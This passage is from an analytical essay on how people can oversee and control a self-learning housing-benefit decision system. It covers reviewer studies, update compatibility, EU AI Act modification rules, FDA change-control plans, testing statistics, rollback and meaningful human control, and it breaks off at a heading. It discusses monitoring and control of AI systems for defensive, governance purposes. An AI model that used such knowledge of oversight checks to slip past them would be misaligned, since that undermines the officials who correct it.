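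Reviewers can also do well without private information if the system shows them where to look. In the United States, a creditor can win a default judgment if the person it sues never responds, and court staff are supposed to check first that the claim is valid. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the supporting passages from the file.

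With the assistant, the students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact such as the date of the last payment. There is little evidence about the most serious defects, because only 11 reviews in each group involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students caught eight of these without the assistant and nine with it.

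Two experiments with general questions suggest that the quotations were important. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims. Showing them the evidence without the model's verdict was the only form of help that was useful when the model was right and harmless when it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

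An official reviewing a housing-benefit refusal could work this way if the system showed the payslips and tenancy agreement but not the score.

### When a better model makes the team worse

None of these studies examined what happens when an update to the system makes reviewers' knowledge of its weaknesses outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a computer game.

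Online workers had to decide whether objects on a production line were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI's recommendation or pay to work out the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, while working out the answer earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. Workers could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

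After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the AI with one that was right 85% of the time. Players earned more if the new version only removed old mistakes. But if it also made mistakes on objects the old version had handled correctly, they earned less than players whose AI never improved.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

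A compatibility score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors. Suppose the old version of the housing-benefit system is wrong about 20 of 100 applications, all from students. An official who knows this checks every student's file and corrects all 20 mistakes. The new version is wrong about only 15 applications, but three are from students and 12 are from self-employed people whom the old version had judged correctly. The official still checks only the students' files and so misses the 12 new errors. The system's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the accuracy of the final decisions has fallen from 100% to 88%. The compatibility score is 68/80, or 0.85.

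Compatibility differs from churn, which counts every changed answer. In this example the update corrected 17 old mistakes and made 12 new ones, so churn is 29%, but only the new mistakes surprise the official.

Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. For a logistic regression that predicted deaths in hospital, the score was 0.40, meaning that the retrained model, though more accurate overall, got 60% of the cases wrong that the original had got right. The score was 0.66 for credit risk and 0.72 for reoffending. A weekly update would usually change far less. But if each update got a random 1% of the cases wrong that the previous version had judged correctly, only about 59% of the cases that were right at the start of the year would stay right through all 52 updates.

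Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors when they retrain:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In the experiments, some compatibility was possible with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) refines the method by adapting updates to individual users, since an error matters more to someone who often sees that kind of case. In one test on existing data, choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the benefit varied widely. The test used no real reviewers, so it cannot show whether they would have adjusted more easily.

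The game probably understates the difficulty for officials. Players learned after every round whether they had been right, and had 75 rounds to get used to the new version. The housing officials may wait months to learn that a refusal was wrong, if they ever do, and the system will have changed many times by then. They may also fail to notice the changes, since the caseworkers in Gosciak's study could not tell a chatbot that was right half the time from one that was always right.

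### When approvals become training data

If the authority records confirmed refusals as correct, the system learns from the officials' mistakes as well as their corrections with each update. Wilson and colleagues point out that people do not oversee a machine just by giving it feedback to learn from. The two jobs can conflict, because the feedback is useful only if the person has judged the case independently.

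A simplified model shows what is at stake. Let e be the number of wrongful refusals that the system proposes each week, c the share of them that officials confirm, and n the number of new mistakes that each update introduces. Assume that similar people apply every week, and that the next version repeats every mistake the officials confirmed and drops every one they corrected. Then

e(next week) = c × e(this week) + n

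and the number of proposed wrongful refusals settles at n / (1 − c). If each update introduces five new mistakes, the long-run results are:

| Share of wrongful refusals that officials confirm | Wrongful refusals proposed each week | Corrected each week | Sent to households each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Officials who confirm 90% of the mistakes let through nine times as many as those who confirm half. Yet officials in every row correct five mistakes a week, because careless reviewers end up with more mistakes to find. An authority that counted only corrections could not tell a good team from a bad one. Real updates average over thousands of cases and would not reproduce each mistake so exactly, but the number of corrections would still be a poor guide to how well officials review.

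In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the Los Angeles court had rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. A model trained on the court's decisions would have learned to accept requests with these defects. The researchers therefore had three trained assistants independently label each case afresh, and used the majority view. Each assistant spent about 14 minutes on a case, whereas the court's attorneys averaged four.

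The housing-benefit authority could not spend 42 minutes labelling every application, but it could have officials who have not seen the score label a sample. It should also record which decisions officials made after seeing the score, so that the update does not count their agreement with it as independent confirmation.

### Conditions for useful review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Sterz and colleagues' account of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which a tired person may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. The legal tests of meaningful involvement concentrate on power and knowledge. In the experiments, reviewers usually had the power to reject the advice, but they lacked a way to tell when it was wrong.

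The most promising way to supply that knowledge is to give reviewers evidence that does not come from the score, as the hotline workers had. Forming their own view first may also help. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. They deferred much less than the caseworkers did, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The switches still did slightly more harm than good, since 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

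Reviewers' motivation is harder to maintain. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. For a self-learning system, somebody would have to keep the list of weaknesses up to date, and reviewers would still need to do some random checks to find new ones.

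Even a reviewer with all these advantages can only apply the rules they are given. The Dutch childcare officials examined files without seeing the risk score, but still demanded ruinous repayments because the policy required it.

The number of corrections is a poor measure of how good the reviewers are, so the authority would have to measure their performance directly. It could mix refusals that it knows to be wrong into the officials' ordinary work, without telling them which ones. If officials confirmed any of these, the authority would reverse them before a letter went out. If officials caught 120 of 200 such files over a year, their true detection rate would probably lie between 53% and 67%. That figure would apply only to the kinds of mistake in the planted files, so the authority would need new files whenever an update changed which mistakes the system makes.

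## How can changes to a system in use be approved, tested and reversed?

The housing-benefit authority has to test an update to find out whether it has added new mistakes, preferably before using it to decide anyone's application. Planted files don't show this, because they only test whether officials catch the system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act does not require such a test for every update. The provider of a self-learning system can assess the planned changes once, in advance, and then let them happen.

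### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The Act applies to high-risk systems whether or not they learn in use, since "adaptiveness" is an optional part of its definition of an AI system. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the provider of a benefits system carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. If the housing-benefit authority had the system built and runs it under its own name, the authority is the provider and assesses its own system.

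The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed them. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this exemption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, which marks the altered passages.

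CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reads the exemption for changes "determined in advance" as covering learning that stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The phrase cannot mean that the provider knows each change, because nobody can list the weights a system will have next year. On this reading the provider approves a range of possible rules, whereas the French Constitutional Council's ruling, on its most natural reading, requires approval of each version. The exemption only spares the provider a new assessment and does not override that ruling or Article 22 of the GDPR.

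### Which weekly updates would need a new assessment?

Suppose the authority's documentation provides for weekly retraining on recorded outcomes, with the same features and the same cut-off, as long as no more than 6% of refusals are wrong. The rules would probably apply to later changes as follows:

| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly update leaves 5% of refusals wrong | No | The authority planned and assessed it |
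| A weekly update raises the share to 7% | Probably | The system has left the limits that the authority assessed |
| An update adds data from bank accounts | Probably | The plan covers only the old features, and new ones may change accuracy and bias |
| Staff lower the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.55 | Unclear | The model is the same, but more households get a refusal |
| A vendor replaces the language model that reads the payslips | Depends on the plan | The replacement may misread different documents |
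| The authority starts using the scores to choose tenants for fraud inspections | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |

The fourth and fifth rows resemble cases that CERRE considers for recruitment software, where an employer adjusts the scoring weights in the vendor's own settings or the vendor replaces the underlying model. CERRE treats even routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications as a possible grey area, because performance may shift between demographic groups. A customer that makes a substantial modification to a system it bought becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. An official who changes a setting could therefore create legal obligations that the authority did not expect.

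A provider that describes its plans broadly will need fewer new assessments. The authority could set the limit in its documentation at 12% instead of 6%, and a rise in wrongful refusals to more than twice the present number would then count as a planned change. It would have to justify that limit as an appropriate level of accuracy, but nobody outside the authority would review the justification unless a regulator asked for it.

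Guidance could narrow this freedom. *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE described in June 2026 as still to come. CERRE suggested lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the existing lists for medical devices. Technical standards are also late, according to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has a guide to conformity assessment with a section on substantial modifications, but the guide cannot settle what counts as substantial for the whole EU.

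Under the same amending law, systems already on the market when the rules start get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes their design. The law's preamble does not explain whether new weights count as a significant change in design, which matters a great deal for a bank whose credit model updates its weights every night.

### Feedback loops, records and monitoring

For systems that continue to learn, *Article 15* specifically requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures, but the article does not prescribe a method. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness more generally.

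The wording fits the housing-benefit system imperfectly. It refers to biased outputs going back in as data, but most of the system's wrongful refusals distort later training because they leave no record. The purpose of the rule suggests that it covers both. It is less certain whether the duty covers a model that people retrain and release, like the Dutch childcare model, although the loop there worked in much the same way.

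To check for bias, the authority may need data that it would not otherwise be allowed to use. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. For deployers, it specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

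Under *Annex IV*, the provider must also keep technical documentation that identifies the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, describes relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The reports must also cover changes determined in advance. This could mean a signed report for each of the 52 weekly versions, or a single report on the plan before the first version. A court would need the weekly reports to find out what anyone knew about the version that refused a household in week 10.

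Finally, the provider must monitor the system in use and look for anything that needs immediate correction. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to benefits. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training chapter for data protection staff, recommends combining the system's logs with reports from its operators and the people affected. The housing-benefit logs would record a refusal at a score of 0.63, but not that the household was eligible.

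### Change control plans for medical software

American regulators have been authorising changes in advance since 2020. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI software two years later. A plan has three parts:

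- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, and whether software or people will put them into effect.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, and considers what the changes do in combination.

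In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real ones. If testing confirms this, the manufacturer can release the new version. If the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it cannot advertise this without a new review, because the plan did not include prediction.

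Assessing the combined effects of changes is especially important when updates are frequent. Suppose the housing-benefit authority accepted any version whose rate of wrongful refusals was at most 0.1 percentage points above the previous week's. Every update could pass, and the rate could still rise from 5% to 10.2% in a year. To prevent this, the authority would have to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

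The first well-known plan, from 2020, covered software that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. There is still little public evidence of how well such plans work, partly because manufacturers keep the test results for later updates in their own quality records and do not routinely submit them. A plan can also miss harm outside the device. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a planned update makes a hospital's surgical risk score more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use that score as an input, and their makers never tested them with the new range of scores. As a result, the ward's alarm system performs worse, although nobody has changed it.

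### What carries over to decisions about rights

The form of these plans would suit a benefits authority well. Staff would have to write down what may change, how they will test it and what result would stop a release, all before they have a new version they want to use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement for human oversight can be justified afterwards as the best possible one. Without a limit set in advance, staff could justify almost any error rate in the same way.

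The standard for testing changes is harder to transfer from medicine to legal decisions. A manufacturer of medical software can often check its results against a biopsy or the patient's later condition. Diagnoses can be disputed too, but a ministry can't change the right one by issuing a stricter policy. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials marked an application as incorrect if a small payment was missing. A new version of the model could have passed every test by matching those labels, even if the policy behind them was too harsh.

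Officials can verify some answers in housing benefit cases, such as whether a household's income is below the limit, but other questions call for judgement, such as whether two tenants live together as a couple. For questions of judgement, the authority could have two officials decide each test case separately, without seeing the score, and send disagreements to a lawyer. If the officials disagree on 10% of such cases, a measured improvement of one percentage point depends heavily on whose answers the test uses.

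There is also no neutral way to add up the errors. An update might prevent 20 wrongful approvals a week but cause five more wrongful refusals, or help families but make more mistakes about students. Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. An FDA plan can require fewer false alarms with no loss of sensitivity, and a benefits plan can similarly set separate limits for each kind of error and each group. But choosing those limits means deciding who bears the risk of mistakes, so the people responsible for policy should make that choice rather than leave it to a software team.

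### Can a week's decisions test an update?

A limit of 6% is useful only if the authority can tell when a version has exceeded it. Suppose an update raises the share of refusals that are wrong from 5% to 7%. Wrongful refusals would rise from about 19 to 27 a week, which is about 400 more a year.

To find the difference, officials would fully check a random sample of refusals by each version, establishing for each household whether it was eligible. Statisticians usually ask for two safeguards. If the versions are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time (the significance level). If the rate really has risen to 7%, the test should detect it 80% of the time (the power). The number of refusals to check from each version is then approximately

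n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.05 and 0.07, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

Most of this number comes from dividing by the squared difference. Wrongful refusals are rare, and their weekly count varies by chance by about four in either direction, so a true increase of eight is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

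The authority refuses about 385 applications a week. Even if officials checked every refusal, a version would have to stay in use for nearly six weeks to produce 2,200. With the 40 random checks a week from the earlier example, reaching 2,200 would take more than a year. If the system is updated weekly, each version is replaced long before it can be tested on enough new cases. With 385 checks of each version, the authority would miss the rise about four times in five, and could reliably detect a rise only if it reached just over 10%.

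Less demanding tests help only a little. If the authority knew from long experience that the old rate was exactly 5%, and looked only for increases, about 820 checks of the new version would be enough, which is still more than two weeks of refusals. Testing every version also produces false alarms. If the authority tests 52 versions a year at the 5% significance level, it should expect two or three apparent changes even if nothing has changed.

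Article 43 allows a provider to let a system keep learning without a new assessment while it stays within the assessed limits. This exemption faces a serious difficulty because, at this size and speed, nobody could tell from new decisions whether the system had stayed within those limits.

### A controlled release

The authority can learn more from fewer checks if it compares the two versions on the same applications before the new one decides anything. It first freezes the live version, which is then no longer self-learning, and lets a copy learn instead. Staff store the frozen version with everything needed to reproduce its decisions.

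They then train a candidate model apart from the live system and test it on past applications kept out of its training, because a model can do well on cases it has learned from and badly on others. Officials should decide the correct outcomes of these test cases afresh, because the stored outcomes leave out most wrongful refusals.

Next, staff replay the test applications through both versions and list the decisions that would change. In the earlier churn example, the candidate version refused 40 people a week whom the live version approved, and approved 40 whom the live version refused. Suppose that 12 of the newly refused people are eligible, but only four of the newly approved people are. The update would then add 12 wrongful refusals a week and remove four, raising the total from 19 to 27, the same increase from 5% to 7% as before.

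The officials need to check only the flips, because both versions give all other applicants the same answer. To detect an imbalance of 12 to four with the same power and significance level, they need about 29 eligible households among the flips. Since 16 of every 80 flips are eligible households, they would check about 145 files, drawn from some 7,000 past applications. The separate samples would have required checking about 4,400 files. An update that moved more eligible households in both directions would need more checks, because the good changes would partly hide the bad ones.

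The list can also show patterns among the applicants affected by the change. If 30 of the 40 newly refused applicants are self-employed, a lawyer can ask why before any of them gets a refusal letter. But replay cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. In this example, both versions would refuse the same 15 eligible households a week, and none of them would be on the list.

Past applications may also differ from the next ones, for instance after a change in the rental market. The authority can run the candidate beside the live version, so that it scores every new application but decides none. If the two versions disagree on 80 applications a week, officials would have the 145 files they need in just under two weeks. The authority could test several candidates at once and still release one every week, but officials would then have to check about 7,500 files a year. With four releases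 a year, they would check about 580, or somewhat more if three months of learning changes more decisions than one week does.

After these tests, a named person decides whether to release the candidate. They should see the results against the limits set beforehand, the list of flips by group, and the errors that officials found. They must be free to refuse, and should sign and date their decision and give reasons. Someone who has to approve a version every week may start to approve them all, much like an official who confirms every refusal, so releasing versions less often also makes approval more careful. The officials who will work with the new version may also need testing. Langer and colleagues leave open whether authorities should repeat tests of human oversight after each update.

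The authority can then start by using the new version for a tenth of applications. This would produce about 38 refusals a week, too few to detect a rise in the share of wrong refusals from 5% to 7%. It would be enough to detect a large fault, such as software that reads monthly rent as annual rent and makes half of the refusals wrong. But identical applicants could get different answers on the same day, depending on which version assessed them. To avoid this, the authority can score everyone with both versions during the trial and send every case where the results differ to an official.

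### Restoring the old version and reopening decisions

If the new version is worse, the authority needs to bring back the old one quickly. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a possible way to make a system robust, but does not require them in every case. Storing the old weights is easy, but the old version may expect data in a format that the authority no longer uses, or depend on a language model that the vendor has withdrawn. Staff should therefore practise restoring the old version before they need to.

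Restoring the weights does not remove the faulty version's wrongful refusals from the training data, so the authority should set these records aside until officials have checked them. The old version may also no longer be lawful if parliament has since raised the income limit. In that case neither version is safe to use, and officials would have to decide the affected applications by hand. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* similarly suggests that a university whose software predicts badly for students from non-traditional backgrounds can have staff make those predictions manually until somebody fixes the software.

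Wrongly refused households still need a remedy after the authority restores the earlier version. Suppose the faulty version was in use for six weeks and refused 2,310 applications, 162 of them wrongly. The authority can rescore all 2,310 with the restored version, which would approve 240. If officials review those 240 files, they will find 72 eligible households. The restored version would also refuse the other 90 eligible households, so they would be found only through successful appeals or a check of all 2,310 refusals.

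It is also appropriate to reopen decisions after a successful update, so that earlier applicants benefit too. At every release, the authority could rescore recent refusals and have officials review those the new version would approve. It should be much slower to reopen approvals, because many legal systems protect people who relied in good faith on a favourable decision, and the Dutch scandal showed that large repayment demands can harm families.

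### Random checks and random grants

Rescoring and replay both compare one version with another, so the authority still needs evidence about people whom every version refuses. For benefits, random checks can provide most of this evidence. Officials can randomly select refusals before the letters go out, decide each selected application in full without seeing the score, and grant the benefit to anyone they find eligible. As with the inspections in two districts, every refused application needs some chance of selection, and the authority must correct for any differences in those chances.

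The objection is that a lottery decides who gets a careful decision. If officials check 40 of the 385 refusals in a week, they will correct about two mistakes, and the authority will send out the other 345 letters knowing that about 17 are probably wrong. The authority can reply that without the lottery all 19 households would have been refused and it would not know how many there were. That justifies using the lottery to measure the error rate, but it does not justify the unchecked refusals. If the rate is too high, the authority has to do more than keep measuring it.

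For loans, a check is often not enough, because no document shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A bank can find out only by lending to a random selection of the people its model would refuse. Those who cannot repay are left with a debt and a worse credit record so that the bank can gather data. The bank could limit this harm by keeping the loans small, choosing applicants near the cut-off and bearing more of the loss itself. It would then learn little about larger loans or applicants with the worst scores.

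Random grants are harder to defend in housing benefit. Since 95% of the refusals are right, 19 of every 20 random grants would go to households not entitled to them. An authority generally has no power to pay people outside the law for an experiment. If it paid provisionally and later reclaimed the money, it would put people who had done nothing wrong in debt. An official can usually answer the same question in an hour without either problem.

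## Which combination of human controls would be adequate?

An official with an hour to spare can usually establish whether a household is entitled to housing benefit. But the authority refuses 20,000 applications a year and its system changes every week, so people have to control the rules as well as check cases. Their control is adequate if they can do four things:

- find out which rule is in force and how it affects different applicants
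- stop a harmful change before it affects anyone
- correct a wrong decision in time to help the household
- answer for both the rule and the decision

An authority can manage one of these and fail at the rest. Australian officials knew exactly how Robodebt calculated debts, but recipients struggled to get wrong debts cancelled. Dutch officials examined every application that the childcare model selected, but nobody could later reconstruct in full how it had selected them. Officials make mistakes too, so control can be adequate without every decision being right, but the authority has to say how many wrongful refusals it would tolerate.

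### How many officials would it take?

Reviewing all 20,000 refusals at 30 minutes each takes 10,000 hours. If a full-time official has about 1,500 hours a year for this work, the authority needs about seven officials. To review all 200,000 applications it needs about 67. The numbers depend heavily on the time per case:

| Time per case | Officials for 20,000 refusals | Officials for 200,000 applications |
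|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 67 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 133 |
| 3 hours | 40 | 400 |

The US state of Nevada has planned to move from the bottom row of the table to the top. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes the state's plan to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee then reviews and signs. A referee could hardly read a long transcript in five minutes, let alone weigh the evidence. One good feature of the plan is that the state's employment department investigates when the referee disagrees with the tool, so a single correction can expose a wider fault.

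Adding staff does not guarantee better results. If reviewers catch 30% of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, 700 remain, and the authority spends about 33 hours of review on each household it helps. If they catch 80%, 200 remain, and the review time per household helped falls to 12.5 hours. The experiments suggest that reviewers do better with evidence that does not come from the score, and such evidence costs little to provide.

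Reviewing the approvals too would take another 60 officials. They would find no wrongful refusals, only wrongful approvals, which can also hurt a household that later has to repay the money. Reviewing a random sample of approvals would show how common these are with far less work.

Relying on appeals alone is cheaper, but if a fifth of the 1,000 wrongly refused households appeal and win, the other 800 get nothing. If a review first catches 30% of the wrongful refusals, appeals would correct another 140 and leave 560 uncorrected.

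Applicants could also opt out in advance and have a human decide their case. *The right to human decision* distinguishes this right from a right to contest a machine's decision before a human and from a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. If a random tenth of applicants opted out, officials would have 20,000 cases to decide, as many as if they reviewed every refusal. Yet they could prevent only about 100 wrongful refusals, because most people who opted out would have received the benefit anyway.

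None of these arrangements stops a harmful update. Suppose an update doubles the yearly number of wrongful refusals from 1,000 to 2,000. Better reviewers would let fewer through, but the number they miss would still double. Reviewers who catch 30% would miss 1,400 instead of 700, and reviewers who catch 80% would miss 400 instead of 200.

### Does the decision need a person at all?

If reviewers miss most mistakes, the authority might do better to improve the machine and drop the reviewers. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four reasons for requiring a human: people might be more accurate, applicants have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, machine decisions might not be properly reasoned or individualized, and automation might harm society more widely. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Machines suit decisions that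 authorities make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, including welfare decisions. In most such cases, Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that they could enforce in court.

Requiring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer. But Huq also recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

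The Flint tool's predictions were easier to check than a benefits model's, because workers who dug up a pipe could see whether the prediction was right. The housing-benefit authority seldom learns that a refusal was wrong.

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequencies. Of all the households that score 0.63, about 63% should turn out to be ineligible. The other 37% are eligible, but the authority refuses them too because the cut-off is 0.60. Even so, 95% of all refusals can be right if most refused households score much higher. Calibration therefore does not protect the individual household, but officials can use calibrated scores to decide which refusals to check most carefully. The scores must also be well calibrated in the version of the system in use, and the authority cannot confirm that from records that leave out most wrongful refusals.

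The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as arguing that people should insist on better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them, and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human flaws do not prove that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection has little force when the question is whether a household's income is below the limit, but more when an official must decide whether two tenants live together as a couple, or whether a family in crisis should lose its benefit over a missing document.

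### Should the public approve the system first?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, agrees that a human reviewer is a poor safeguard but opposes letting the machine decide alone by default. In his survey of 41 laws, bills and guidance documents, he uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. So his criticism applies to case-level review and does not rule out system-level control.

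He finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. A benefits authority can avoid this contradiction by using the score only to decide which applications an official examines. The score then has a purpose even though the official decides without it.

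Green also objects that reviewers take the blame for other people's choices. After a facial recognition system in Detroit produced a false match, police wrongly arrested a Black man. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

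He therefore proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would write a report on three questions:

- Does the use cross a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights, that no gain in accuracy could excuse?
- How much individual discretion does the decision need?
- Has the agency shown, with rigorous and transparent tests, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes?

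Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. Otherwise, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system.

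The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on surveillance technology and get the city council's approval at a public meeting before using it.

This procedure would have forced the Dutch benefits office to defend its use of nationality before the model selected anyone. It also makes leaders answer for the system, which having someone sign a refusal does not. Its weakness is that a self-learning system keeps changing after approval. If a council approves the housing-benefit system in January after seeing test results for one version, the system will have changed more than 20 times by June. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring how officials use an algorithm, but for a self-learning system they would also need a rule on which changes require the report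 to go back to the council.

### Can anyone control a system that changes itself?

Amnesty International would ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions about people's rights. Such a ban is simple to state, and nobody has to monitor a system that keeps changing. It also gives up the gains from learning, though these are small in housing benefit decisions. The French rule, as most naturally read, keeps most of those gains by letting the system learn between versions that people approve.

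Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to judge whether more freedom than this would be acceptable. They developed their theory for autonomous weapons but apply it equally to decisions by machine learning. On their account, taking part in each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to have control. They set two conditions for such control.

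The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got good results by detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would therefore have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The condition thus concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. To test the housing-benefit system, officials could take a refused application and lower only the income, from just above the legal limit to just below it. If the result stays the same, the system is not tracking the law. If the result changes when they replace an irregular income with a regular one of the same amount, the system is relying on an irrelevant feature, as the program relied on snow.

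The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, at the housing-benefit authority, a data scientist might know that the model misjudges students while the director signs its annual report believing that it treats everyone equally well.

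A self-learning system has trouble meeting either condition. Learning can improve tracking, for example when the rental market shifts. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and the authority refuses too few people each week to verify that week's version.

Tracing is less clear-cut. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must answer for the result even though they could not predict it. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. By the same reasoning, a director who lets the system update itself must answer for the rules that follow. But tracing also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. A director who approved only the learning method could not have stopped the rules of week 10, because nobody knew them in advance.

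A self-learning system could probably meet both conditions if its updates stayed within a range that officials had tested in full. For housing benefit, that range would have to be narrow, so the system could learn little. Approving each version is more practical.

The theory does not guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have full control of a system and use it for bad ends. A model that carried out the Dutch policy of reclaiming a whole benefit over a small shortfall would have tracked the reasons of the officials in charge, so only a change of policy could have helped those families.

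### From a signature to a review

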